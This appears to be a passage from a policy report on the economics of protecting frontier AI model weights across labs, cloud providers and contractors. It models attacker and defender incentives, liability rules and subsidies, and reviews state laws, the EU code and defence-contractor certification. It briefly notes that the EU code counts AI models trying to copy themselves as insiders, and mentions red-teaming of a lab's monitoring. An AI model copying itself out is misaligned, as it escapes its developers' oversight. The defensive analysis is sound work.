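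Under the auction rule, whoever puts more effort into a target wins it for certain. The attacker then does best to attack only one target, chosen at random, with an amount of effort the defender can't predict. Under the lottery rule, the attacker does best to attack every target equally, because the first bit of effort at each one achieves the most.

Kovenock and colleagues tested both rules on 96 students at Purdue University. Each pair fought over four targets, and the defender's prize was 200 tokens. The table shows the results for attacker's prizes of 40 and 80 tokens. The predicted chances of success come from an earlier version of the paper, Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2010).

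| Rule and attacker's prize | Attacker's predicted success | Actual success | Attackers who hit at most one target | Defenders who covered all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, 40 | 40% | 33% | 89% | 87% |
| Auction, 80 | 69% | 68% | 81% | 62% |
| Lottery, 40 | 52% | 51% | 54% | 92% |
| Lottery, 80 | 74% | 68% | 51% | 84% |

The theory predicted how often attackers won well, but it poorly predicted how they attacked under the lottery rule, where they attacked one target or none more than half the time. Kovenock and colleagues think students concentrated their effort because one success was enough to win. Doing so probably reduced their earnings. With the heaviest spenders left out, single-target attacks earned an average of 3.8 tokens when the prize was 40, compared with 6.7 for attacks on all four targets. With everyone included, the difference almost disappears.

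If real thieves also concentrate on one holder at a time, each holder will see few attacks even when thieves attack often. Under the auction rule with the smaller prize, the attacker in theory strikes some target in 80 per cent of rounds, but any given target in only 20 per cent. A cloud provider that saw no attempts on a lab's weights for a year would therefore have learned little about whether anyone is trying to steal them.

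The students in the experiment knew what the other side stood to gain, and their four targets were identical. Thieves who can tell the holders of model weights apart have no reason to choose at random. Like the earlier contest models, the experiment gave one defender control of all the targets.

### Waiting for an attack

With so many possible routes, a defender may not know which to close first. Böhme and Moore argue that it can be rational to close a few, wait to see where attackers get in, and then repair the damage. They call this the *iterated weakest link*.

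In their model, a defender faces 25 possible threats and can block each at a known price. The defender knows only roughly what each attack would cost to carry out. The attacker knows the exact costs and, in each round, uses the cheapest open route if it is profitable. The table compares a defender who must buy all defences at the start with one who can add more after each attack.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | One chance: defences bought | One chance: rounds with an attack | Can add later: defences bought at the start | Can add later: rounds with an attack |
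|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At moderate uncertainty, the patient defender suffers more attacks but gets a better return on its security spending, 53 per cent compared with 31, because it wastes less on routes that nobody would have used. Low security spending can therefore be sensible even for a company that bears all the losses itself. Böhme and Moore point out that their model leaves out harm to the public, and that this harm could make it necessary to require companies to spend more.

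The main example is payment cards. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases where nobody checks the card. They moved faster than the banks had expected, and many banks later gave customers card readers for online payments. The banks could learn from their mistakes because one fraudulent purchase is a small loss and a bank can cancel the card.

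In the model, each attack costs $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million, so the defender can survive many mistakes. But a lab can use what it learns from a theft of its weights to protect only its later models.

Suppose a lab has 38 possible routes to close, the number of attack vectors on RAND's original list, and only one of them would work for a thief, but the lab doesn't know which. If every route costs the same to close, the lab can either pay to close all 38 or wait, bear the cost of one theft, and then pay to close the right one. If a theft costs the lab $1 billion, waiting is cheaper only if each route costs more than $27 million to close. If we also count $5 billion of harm to the public, that threshold rises to $162 million.

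Those figures assume that the lab notices the first theft. If it notices only half of all thefts, it will lose two models on average before it learns which route to close, so waiting makes sense only at twice those prices.

Repairs also have to be quick. In the model, a new defence is ready by the next round. But according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the isolated buildings and staff vetting needed against the strongest states can take years to put in place, so a lab that started after a theft would leave several more models exposed in the meantime. They advise labs that might need such protection to start planning early. Böhme and Moore's results also support acting early. When uncertainty is moderate, large costs that a defender can't recover lead it to buy more protection at the start.

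A lab protecting one set of weights is closer to the defender with a single chance, who buys no protection when very unsure which attacks are cheap. RAND's experts disagreed widely about what the strongest states can do, so a lab could conclude that partial defenses against them would waste money. Anthropic's decision to put the most skilled state attackers out of scope may partly reflect this reasoning.

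Labs can find their weaknesses before anyone steals a model, as Anthropic did when it let a METR employee attack its monitoring system. They can also learn from breaches at other companies. After hackers poisoned LiteLLM, any lab could check whether its own software automatically installed the newest version of every package. Waiting for flaws like these to appear and then repairing them is reasonable because a company can fix them in days. It is much less reasonable for flaws in a building, which take longer to fix.

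Attackers can also wait before stealing. Suppose an intelligence service has a planted employee it can use only once, because the theft would expose them. If the value of the lab's best model doubles every six months and the service has a 20 per cent chance of losing the employee in that time, the expected value of waiting six months is 1.6 times that of stealing now. Waiting remains the better choice until the six-month risk of losing access exceeds 50 per cent. A lab may therefore already have an intruder inside even if it sees no sign of theft.

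A lab makes such waiting riskier by changing credentials often and vetting staff repeatedly. Some thieves will lose their access before they use it, and others will steal earlier and get a less capable model. A public timetable for better security can also make waiting riskier. Anthropic has said it plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, which gives anyone with access to its present systems a reason to act before then.

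## Which policy instrument suits which structure

A lab can act against patient intruders on its own. Most of the other shortfalls come from parties with no reason to spend more on security, so correcting them requires changing incentives. Governments and labs could use fines, subsidies, liability rules, standards and gifts of equipment, or reduce the number of parties that hold the weights. An instrument that works for one structure can be useless or harmful in another.

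### Total effort: charge or pay the cheapest provider

When security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the party with the highest benefit-cost ratio does all the work, even if another party could do it for less. Varian proposes fining the lowest-cost provider an amount equal to everyone else's losses if the system fails. In the running example, a unit of security costs the contractor $2 million and the lab $10 million. A fine of $1,100 million, added to the $4 million the contractor would lose anyway, makes it weigh the whole group's losses. It then supplies ln(1,104/2), or 6.31 units, the amount a single owner would choose, and the chance of theft falls from 1 to 0.2 per cent.

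But a fine works only if the contractor can pay it. The lab does all the security work until the contractor's benefit-cost ratio exceeds the lab's ratio of 100. The contractor would need $196 million in assets to reach that point, so fining one with less would have no effect.

Hiring the contractor is easier for the lab. At $2 million a unit, the lab would buy 6.21 units for $12.4 million instead of spending $46 million on 4.61 units of its own. For open-source software, this means paying the people who already maintain a package.

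Hiring works less well when several similar companies benefit, because each would like another to pay. The three identical cloud providers supply a total of 3.00 units, when 4.09 would be best. A subsidy covering two-thirds of the cost of each unit would raise the total to 4.09, because each provider receives one-third of the benefit. A fixed public contribution, such as 2 free units from a government, would leave the total at 3.00, because the providers would cut their own combined effort by 2. Kunreuther and Heal mention the same problem in Orszag and Stiglitz's model of fire departments, where more public spending tends to reduce what homeowners spend themselves.

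### Best shot: pay one good source to serve everyone

Grossklags and colleagues find that, when the parties are identical, central direction helps more in best shot than in the other two classic structures. Their planner tells one party to protect fully and the others to do nothing. They also conclude that no party would protect without a planner, but this is true only if all the parties must behave alike. If protection costs less than both the expected loss and insurance, it is also a Nash equilibrium for one party to protect while the rest free-ride. The difficulty is agreeing on which one protects.

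Labs could gain a lot by funding threat intelligence together. Suppose ten labs each value good warnings at $100 million, and a unit of research costs $5 million. A lab working alone would buy 3.00 units for $15 million and miss 5 per cent of threats. If all ten paid one body to do the research, they would buy 5.30 units for $2.65 million each and miss only 0.5 per cent.

State agencies are obvious candidates for some of this work because, as Gekker and colleagues point out, they have classified intelligence and offensive tools that private security teams lack. Gekker and colleagues propose that these agencies test labs' defences by attacking them. But an agency that learns of a flaw may prefer to keep it secret and use it, which is a reason to pay a second source as well. If each source independently misses a tenth of threats, both will miss only 1 per cent.

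Labs that share what they know with competitors risk breaking antitrust law or inviting lawsuits. Gekker and colleagues suggest safe harbours, legal protection for companies that share in good faith. They add that warnings have to go out quickly, because a flaw found today may be irrelevant within months.

Requiring every company to do its own full research would be a poor substitute, since most of the effort would be wasted. Grossklags and colleagues warn that staff may come to ignore such a policy, and cite a survey in which 35 per cent of white-collar employees admitted breaking their employers' security rules.

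### Weakest link: why strict liability fails and negligence works

Under *strict liability*, a party that causes a loss pays for it however careful it was, but under a *negligence* rule it pays only if it took less than a required level of precaution, called the due-care standard. Varian shows that negligence produces the best outcome in a weakest-link problem, while strict liability does not generally do so.

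Suppose the law makes the contractor pay all the others' losses after a theft. The contractor would then be willing to exert up to 6.31 units of effort. But the lab and the cloud provider, sure of full compensation, would exert none. Theft becomes certain because security depends on the lowest effort. The same rule does no harm when security depends on total effort, because the other parties should do nothing anyway.

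Dividing the loss differently rarely helps. Let *Lᵢ* be the part of the total loss *V* that party *i* ends up bearing, *cᵢ* its cost per unit, and *C* the cost of a unit for all three. Party *i* will go up to ln(*Lᵢ*/*cᵢ*), and the best joint level is ln(*V*/*C*), or 4.17. Everyone is willing to reach that level only if

*Lᵢ* = (*cᵢ*/*C*)*V*

for each party. The lab would have to bear $649 million, the cloud provider $325 million and the contractor $130 million. Any other division gives at least one party less than it needs, and that party holds the rest down. A court would therefore have to know what security costs each company.

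A government could instead fine each company the full amount of the others' losses and keep the money. Each company would then have $1,104 million at stake. The lab has the highest cost, so it would stop first, at 4.70 units, and the other two could match it. That level is slightly too high because each company ignores what its partners spend to keep up.

Now let the law set due care at 4.17 units. A party below the standard pays for everyone's losses, and a party that meets it owes nothing. If the other two comply, a party that chooses a lower effort *x* expects to pay

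*cᵢx* + *V* exp(−*x*)

For a party below the standard, a little more effort costs *cᵢ* per unit and saves *V* exp(−*x*) per unit. That saving equals *C*, or $17 million, at the standard of 4.17 units, and is greater at any lower effort. Because each party's cost per unit is below *C*, each gains by raising its effort to the standard, where it also escapes liability for the others' losses. It has no reason to go further because its partners stop there.

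Negligence liability also reduces the doubt that causes coordination failures. A company that complies can claim damages from a partner that didn't, so it risks less by going first.

Meeting the standard would still cost the contractor more than it could lose in a theft. The contractor would leave unless the lab raised its fee enough to make the work worthwhile, so the lab would be paying for much of the contractor's compliance.

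The regulator or court also has to choose how strict the standard is. Setting it one unit too low costs the three companies $12.2 million in total, while setting it one unit too high costs them $6.3 million. If the regulator or court is unsure, it should therefore lean towards a stricter standard.

### A contractor that cannot pay

Economists and lawyers call a party *judgment-proof* if it can't pay everything it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) compares how such parties behave under strict liability and negligence.

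Suppose the contractor has assets of $20 million. A theft would cost it those assets and the $4 million of business, for a total stake of $24 million. If it ignores the standard, its best choice is ln(24/2), or 2.48 units, which leaves an 8.3 per cent chance of theft. Its security and expected losses then cost $7.0 million, compared with $8.4 million if it complies, so it prefers to risk being sued. The lab and the cloud provider, which can pay damages, still have to meet the standard to be safe from claims, so they waste $25 million on effort above the contractor's level.

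Negligence can work even when a company can't pay for all the damage. The contractor would comply if it had at least $45 million in assets, although the damages could reach $1,100 million. Under strict liability, it would need $126 million at risk to choose 4.17 units. Shavell proves that, in general, negligence starts to produce proper care at a lower level of wealth than strict liability does. A party that meets the negligence standard escapes liability completely, while under strict liability more care only makes a claim less likely.

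The table shows the assets, in millions of dollars, that each party would need to have left after a theft for the standard to bind it. The stricter standard, 5.88 units, also accounts for $5 billion of harm to the public.

| Party | Due care of 4.17 units | Due care of 5.88 units |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | None, since it already wants more | 745 |
| Cloud provider | 63 | 598 |
| Contractor | 45 | 262 |

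Under the stricter standard even the lab might be judgment-proof, if a theft destroyed most of its value.

One remedy Shavell considers is for the government to require a minimum level of assets, but this shuts out firms that could easily pay for the harm they cause on average. His example is a chemical plant whose worst accident would cost several million dollars, but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. Requiring contractors to hold $45 million would likewise exclude many small testing firms, including careful ones.

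Compulsory insurance works if the insurer can see how careful its client is. An insurer covering the contractor's full liability would charge about $92 million at 2.48 units of effort and almost nothing if the contractor met the standard, so the contractor would comply. If the insurer can't observe effort, the premium doesn't depend on it, and the contractor goes back to 0.69 units, its choice when only its own $4 million is at stake. Thieves then succeed half the time, which is far worse than if the contractor were uninsured with $20 million to lose. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) draws the same distinction between insurers that can and cannot observe care.

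State attacks are particularly hard to insure against because they are rare and often secret. Twenty years of experience across all the labs without a theft would still be statistically compatible with a yearly risk of up to 14 per cent, and an insurer could justify basing its premium on almost any risk below that. One flaw in a shared product could also produce claims from many clients at once.

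Kunreuther and Heal explain that an insurer normally pays its own client's losses no matter who caused them, so the premium doesn't reflect the danger a client poses to its partners. A single insurer covering the whole group would want to charge for that danger, because it would pay for the partners' losses too. A lab could arrange something similar by buying one policy for itself and its suppliers.

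The most direct remedy is for the lab to inspect the contractor before granting access. The lab can refuse to issue a login until the contractor has reached 4.17 units, and this remedy doesn't depend on the contractor being able to pay damages later.

### Paying for the weakest party's security

The lab can also reimburse all its partners' effort. It then pays $17 million for each unit of joint security and has $1,000 million at stake, so it chooses ln(1,000/17), or 4.07 units. The chance of theft falls to 1.7 per cent. The lab chooses only slightly less than 4.17 units, because it doesn't count its partners' losses. After spending $69 million, it is still about $420 million better off than when everyone stays at 0.69.

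A payment to improve security only works if it depends on the recipient's effort. In Varian's model, an unconditional gift of cash doesn't change a party's preferred effort, which depends on its benefit-cost ratio and not on its wealth. Equipment such as managed laptops is harder to divert than cash, which a contractor could spend on its offices.

*Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) studies the choice between giving money and giving help in kind, using two countries that can each help the other before deciding how much to contribute. *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) describes the result: money can be better for both countries than help in kind if they are equally good at producing the public good. Help in kind may only replace what the recipient would have bought. A lab and a small contractor are unlikely to be equally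 good at security, so the case for money is weaker for them.

Lei and colleagues tested the two kinds of help on students in New Zealand. They paired a rich player with a poor one for 30 rounds and chose the payoffs so that, in theory, each kind of help would produce a joint level of 3. The table gives the average level in the last 20 rounds.

| Starting wealth | Help in kind only | Money only | Giver could choose |
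|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 and 3.75 | 2.20 | 2.42 | 2.36 |
| 8.25 and 1.75 | 2.77 | 2.46 | 2.89 |

Money worked better for the more equal pairs, mainly because they coordinated better and wasted less. Help in kind worked better for the very unequal pairs, where poor players tended to keep too much of any cash for themselves. A lab and its contractor are much more like the very unequal pairs. But the players' gifts came with no conditions, while a lab can put conditions in a contract and check that they are met. A conditional payment could work as well as equipment if the lab can see how the contractor spends the money.

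Rich players who could choose generally preferred to give in kind, even in the more equal pairs, where doing so wasn't always in their interest. Labs might make the same mistake with a large cloud provider, which probably knows better than the lab how to secure its own buildings.

### Fewer holders

Neither negligence liability nor a safety standard gives a lab a reason to limit the number of copies. Shavell notes that companies that only have to follow safety rules don't pay for the harm that remains, so they do too much of the risky activity. In the earlier example of five equally careful holders, the fifth copy adds 1.8 percentage points to the yearly chance of a leak. If a leak causes $5 billion of external harm, that copy costs the public about $92 million a year, even if its holder meets every requirement. A yearly charge of that size would make the lab take the harm into account. A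 limit on the number of holders would be simpler, but it would block even a copy worth more than $92 million a year.

Removing holders also has costs. In Brooks's example of a square island, two owners who protect their land separately may build dykes with a total length of five sides, when four would be enough if they worked together. A lab that builds its own data centre gives up similar savings.

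Moving several labs' models to one provider could create a single point of failure. Suppose five labs each use a different provider, and each provider has a 2 per cent yearly chance of a theft. If all five labs moved to one provider, a single break-in could expose every model. The move would still reduce the chance that at least one model is stolen if the shared provider's yearly risk were below 9.6 per cent, but it would reduce the expected number of stolen models only if that risk were below 2 per cent. The expected number matters more if the models have different dangerous abilities, while the chance of at least one theft matters more if the first theft would do most of the harm.

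A provider with five models is also a more attractive target than a provider with one, so its risk would probably rise. Reducing the number of holders for each model is safer than putting all the models in one place. A small contractor's unnecessary copy is the best one to remove, because deleting it doesn't concentrate more models at any other holder.

### Contagion: move the parties that move the rest

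Where breaches spread, a tax on unprotected parties can make protection worthwhile even if everyone else is careless. Kunreuther and Heal calculate that the tax has to exceed

*c* − *p*(*L* − *X*)

The tax needed to make a party protect itself depends on the cost of protection, the chance of a breach that starts at that party, the loss from a breach, and the expected loss that unprotected partners impose on it. In an example with two airlines, screening costs 95 but is worth only 80 to an airline whose partner doesn't screen, so a tax just above 15 on airlines that don't screen is enough to make screening worthwhile. With ten airlines, the tax needed falls to about 13. In a network of ten computers, where one breach can reach every machine, the tax has to be about 82, which is most of the cost of protection.

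A subsidy for protecting has the same effect on each party's choice as a tax of the same size on not protecting. But the government has to pay the subsidy to everyone who protects, while nobody pays the tax if everyone protects.

Subsidising only the group whose investment would lead the rest to invest is often cheaper than subsidising everyone. In the AI supply chain, a government or a group of labs could start by subsidising security work on widely used software such as LiteLLM and the scanner Trivy, whose developers bear little of the harm that a breach causes. In Shafran's experiment, however, paying in full for two players' protection did little to persuade the others to invest. Even if nobody followed, safer software would still protect every company that installed it.

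Kunreuther and Heal also suggest a narrower rule, requiring airlines to screen only the bags they transfer to another airline. An equivalent rule for AI suppliers would cover only the connections between companies, so a contractor would have to protect the logins and software it shares with a lab but not its other systems. This would cost less than securing the whole firm, but it would work only if an intruder in the unprotected systems couldn't reach the shared logins and software.

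Trade associations could enforce such rules without a government. Kunreuther and Heal propose that the airline association IATA require screening, and that its members refuse bags from airlines that don't comply. In *IDS Models of Airline Security* (2005), Heal and Kunreuther find that if every airline invested in security, profits could rise significantly for individual airlines and the whole industry over a wide range of conditions, so airlines may have good reason to join. Labs that share suppliers could refuse to work with any supplier that fails a common inspection. They would need legal advice first, because an agreement among competitors to boycott a supplier can break antitrust law.

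### Weakest target: one floor for all the labs

Labs that compete to be harder to rob than one another need a common minimum level of security. Suppose five labs each pay $10 million per unit of security, and a thief attacks the least protected lab, succeeding with probability e^(−s) if it has s units. Raising the minimum by one unit then costs the labs $50 million in total. If a theft costs the victim $1,000 million and the public $5,000 million, the best minimum is ln(6,000/50), or 4.79 units, and thieves succeed 0.8 per cent of the time. If only the labs' losses counted, the best minimum would be 3.00 units.

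A single security floor can waste money if the models differ. A lab whose model is worth a tenth as much to a thief as the others could spend $23 million less without becoming a more attractive target than they are. A floor that rises with a model's abilities would avoid this cost, but somebody would have to measure those abilities and update the ranking of models as new ones appeared.

Floors can also be wasteful within one supply chain. If the lab, the cloud provider and the contractor hold separate copies, the contractor should do the most because its costs are lowest. The best mixture costs about $87 million and leaves a 1.5 per cent chance of any theft. A uniform floor with the same result would cost about $90 million. The waste is small here, and probably smaller than the cost of arguing over a separate standard for each company.

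### External harm: public rules and public money

None of the private bargains covers harm to people outside the supply chain, so every structure needs some public rule or public money once that harm is large. The amount taxpayers spend depends heavily on the type of subsidy. To bring the three cooperating companies from 4.17 units to the best level of 5.88, a subsidy on every unit would have to cover 82 per cent of the cost. Taxpayers would spend $82 million to save the public an expected $63 million. If the companies had to reach 4.17 at their own expense and the government paid only for the rest, taxpayers would spend at most $29 million.

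Gekker and colleagues' timetable suggests a similar division. They estimate that labs could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need help from national security agencies. They propose shared secure facilities, perhaps at the US Department of Energy's laboratories, and public funding for measures that a company can't justify commercially. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to labs. They disclose that their recommendations could increase demand for its services, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

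A government could also extend liability from a contractor to the lab that hired it. Shavell considers this useful when the newly liable party has assets and can control the other. If the lab were liable for the public's losses as well as its partners', and reimbursed its partners' effort, it would choose 5.88 units of effort, the best level. But the lab would need enough money left after a theft to pay for those losses.

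### Rules in advance or lawsuits afterwards

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) sets out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Labs know far more than regulators about their own systems, which favours liability. Contractors' limited assets and the secrecy of many thefts favour regulation. It is harder to say which system would cost less to run. Lawsuits arise only after a theft, while inspectors have to visit every year, but a court would need a great deal of evidence to trace a leak through several companies.

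Negligence liability can work despite secrecy if the contractor can pay. A contractor with ample assets would comply with the 4.17 standard if it thought it had even a 5 per cent chance of having to pay after a theft. The contractor with only $20 million would not comply even if it were certain to be caught. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using both is generally better than relying on either alone. For model weights, the regulator could set a minimum standard for everyone with access, and courts could apply a higher standard to companies that can pay damages.

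Both depend on somebody being able to observe effort. An auditor can easily count hardware keys and signed policies, but would find it much harder to tell whether staff check the alarms. If 1.5 of the contractor's 4.17 units were paperwork that protected nothing, the real chance of theft would be 6.9 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent, and the audit would still show full compliance. The contractor might even prefer paperwork if it slows the business less.

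Gekker and colleagues therefore want standards to specify things that an inspector can measure, such as how quickly a company detects an intruder, instead of requiring "adequate" protection. Hiring people to attack the system is an even better test because a company can't pass it with documents alone, though a simulated attack can also miss weaknesses. The experts in their study ranked specifications for such tests second among all priorities for cost-effectiveness.

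The table matches each structure to the instrument that best corrects it.

| Structure | What goes wrong | Best instrument | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Most parties free-ride, and the cheapest provider may do nothing | Pay the cheapest provider, or fine it for the others' losses | A fine fails if the provider can't pay |
| Best shot | Several parties duplicate the work, or nobody does it well | Fund one or two capable bodies to serve everyone | The body may withhold what it knows |
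| Weakest link, if all parties can pay | The party with the lowest benefit-cost ratio limits everyone | Negligence with a due-care standard | Effort is hard to observe |
| Weakest link, if one party can't pay | That party ignores the threat of a lawsuit | Inspection before access, help in kind, or removal of its access | The lab bears most of the cost |
| Contagion | Careless partners make protection less worthwhile | Subsidise the group that tips the rest, and set rules for shared connections | The others may not follow |
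| Weakest target | Labs spend money to divert thieves to one another | A common floor, ideally higher for more capable models | Somebody has to rank the models |
| Any structure with external harm | Nobody in the supply chain counts the public's losses | A public standard, with public money only for security above it | The government has to estimate the harm |

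## What current laws, codes and contracts require of each party

A security standard for model weights would have to apply to the cloud provider and the contractor as well as the lab, because a thief could steal the weights through any one of them. The American state laws passed so far apply only to the lab and let it write its own standard. The EU's code is more demanding and covers some outsiders indirectly, through the lab, but it sets no duties for a cloud company that only stores another company's model.

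### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed very similar laws: *California SB 53* (2025); New York's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act; and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs must publish a safety framework from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
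| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |

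The main duties fall on a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. It must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised copying or modification by insiders or outsiders.

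None of the three laws sets a security level or specifies which attackers a lab must be able to stop. A lab that promised RAND's SL2 and delivered it would comply, while a lab that promised SL4 and reached only SL3 could be fined. This gives labs a reason to make weak or vague promises.

The fines are also small. Suppose the lab in the running example had promised 5.88 units of security, the best level when the public's losses are included, and its partners kept pace. If it stopped at the 4.61 units it prefers, it would save $12.7 million and add $7.2 million to its expected loss, for a net gain of $5.5 million. A single $1 million fine wouldn't outweigh that gain, but six would. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation under the California law.

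A cloud company has these duties only if it trains a frontier model itself, and its framework has to cover only its own models. Google's framework for Gemini, for example, would not have to cover the copies of Claude in Google's data centres. Contractors have no duties under any of the three laws. Giving a model to an outside tester doesn't count as deploying it, so it doesn't trigger the report that a lab must publish with each new model.

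The security clause also doesn't cover smaller labs. A company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue has to report serious incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a plan for protecting its weights. This leaves a gap if attackers look for the weakest target, and the gap may grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

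New York law requires large developers to file a statement naming their main owners. It doesn't require them to name the companies that hold their weights, although that information would be more useful for security. The law also preserves a developer's right to argue that another party was responsible for any harm. After a leak at a contractor, a lab could therefore blame the contractor, which has no duties under the law.

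### Thefts that nobody has to report

Under all three laws, unauthorised access to weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A lab would also have to report wider catastrophic harm. But if an intelligence service stole weights and the theft had not yet hurt anyone, the lab could choose not to report it, leaving other labs without a warning.

New York considered stricter wording. One earlier State Senate text counted the theft of weights as a safety incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. The Senate also proposed that labs describe reasonable protections against theft, including by "sophisticated actors", but only for models within the developer's control. It is debatable whether a copy on a cloud provider's disks would have met that condition. Neither provision is in the amended act, and *NY Overhauls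 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes that act as bringing New York into line with California.

New York's Department of Financial Services may still do more than the new act requires. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. Its existing rules make banks and insurers set minimum security practices for their outside service providers, which is close to what a lab's suppliers need. The act lets the department require additional reports from labs, so it could probably ask where their weights are stored, but its power to set a minimum level of security is much less clear.

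### What the Illinois auditor can check

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the lab, and the lab can't make payment depend on the result. The lab must show the auditor unredacted versions of what it publishes. The auditor reports on whether the lab has substantially complied with the law and on the lab's internal controls, including which employees and contractors are responsible for carrying them out.

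The audit should make it harder for a lab to claim protections it doesn't have. But the auditor compares the lab with the lab's own framework, so a lab with a weak framework can pass. The law also gives the auditor no right to enter a cloud provider's building, so the lab would have to obtain that right by contract.

The lab publishes a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days, and state officials who ask for the report may also receive a redacted version. A lab's partners would learn more than they do now, because an outsider would have checked the parts they can't see, but the redactions might still hide which controls had failed.

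Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that government agencies should be able to set minimum safety measures and enforce them. That would address the main weakness of the state laws, though an agency would need enough technical staff to keep the measures up to date.

### The EU's code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to protect those models adequately. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one voluntary way to comply, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company can show compliance by other means. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the code, while Meta has refused. The experts who led the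 drafting of the code's security chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement published with the final text.

Each signatory sets its own "Security Goal", which names the attackers it intends to keep out. Unlike the state laws, the code sets a minimum. The goal must cover insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This closely matches RAND's third class of attacker, so the minimum is roughly SL3. The goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", which could include nation-states, but each company decides which actors to expect.

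The code's definition of insiders includes senior researchers, industrial spies who have taken jobs at the lab, and AI models that try to copy themselves. Anthropic's August risk report put sophisticated insiders out of scope, which is hard to reconcile with that definition unless the company has given the Commission a fuller account.

To meet its goal, a signatory has to adopt a list of measures or explain how something else achieves the same result. Several of them deal directly with the problem of many copies:

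- a secure register of every device and location where the weights are stored
- an alert if someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage
- encryption of weights in storage and in transit
- limits on who can enter the data centres, with regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices
- background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to the weights
- checks of training data for signs of tampering

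The register would include a copy that an engineer made for an experiment and then forgot. It should also include copies at cloud providers, because it covers all locations. A lab that rents its machines needs its provider's agreement to restrict entry to the building. The code therefore gives labs some reason to seek flow-down clauses, but doesn't require them.

The code sets an explicit condition for only one group of partners, outside testers, who must have appropriate information security to qualify as independent evaluators. The signatory must also consider the security risks of giving testers deeper access to a model.

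The code leaves a lot to judgement. Labs must protect weights during use with special hardware "as appropriate", and must get independent security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate. A lab that overrates its expertise may therefore skip a review, even though it probably needs one the most.

The security commitment exempts models that are less capable than an openly downloadable one. This is sensible, but a model can be less capable overall and still have one dangerous ability that the open model lacks. It is unclear whether the exemption applies to such a model.

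The Commission's AI Office receives each company's model report without redactions, except those required by national security law. It can therefore compare the labs' security, which the public and the labs' partners can't do as well. Signatories must also report a theft of weights within five days of learning of it, even if nobody has been hurt.

The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. For Anthropic, 3 per cent of annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would be about $2 billion. A fine of that size could change a large lab's security budget, though the Commission would first have to show that the lab had broken the act.

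Britain has a voluntary code that covers more kinds of organisation. The UK government added "data custodians" to the groups the code addresses and planned to turn it into an international standard through ETSI, a European standards body. Naming these groups makes clear who should do what, but a contractor with little at stake has no reason to follow a voluntary code.

### Federal measures

No general federal law sets a minimum level of security for model weights. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass something similar, the Daily Herald reported. Crowell & Moring describes a federal executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers. Labs with much to lose might welcome the agency's help, but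 a voluntary scheme has less effect on parties that have decided security isn't worth the money.

Congress has been more willing to set conditions on what the government buys. The defence authorisation act for 2026, signed in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework is to cover model weights and the companies that store or host the department's AI, and to build on the department's existing scheme for its suppliers. It would therefore apply directly to cloud providers, but only for AI connected with defence contracts.

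### How the Defense Department passes duties down

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is probably the closest existing precedent for a supply chain around model weights. Defence contractors share designs and other sensitive information with thousands of smaller firms, and a thief can steal a design from any of them.

The US Department of Defense has required contractors to apply 110 security controls to sensitive unclassified information since the end of 2017, but before the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) it mostly took their word that they did. Its inspector general found in 2019 that contractors were not applying the controls consistently. Under CMMC, a company has to show that it meets the level a contract requires before it can win that contract.

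| Level | What the company handles | Security requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic information about a contract | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | The company or an accredited outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The sensitive information most at risk from advanced hackers | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

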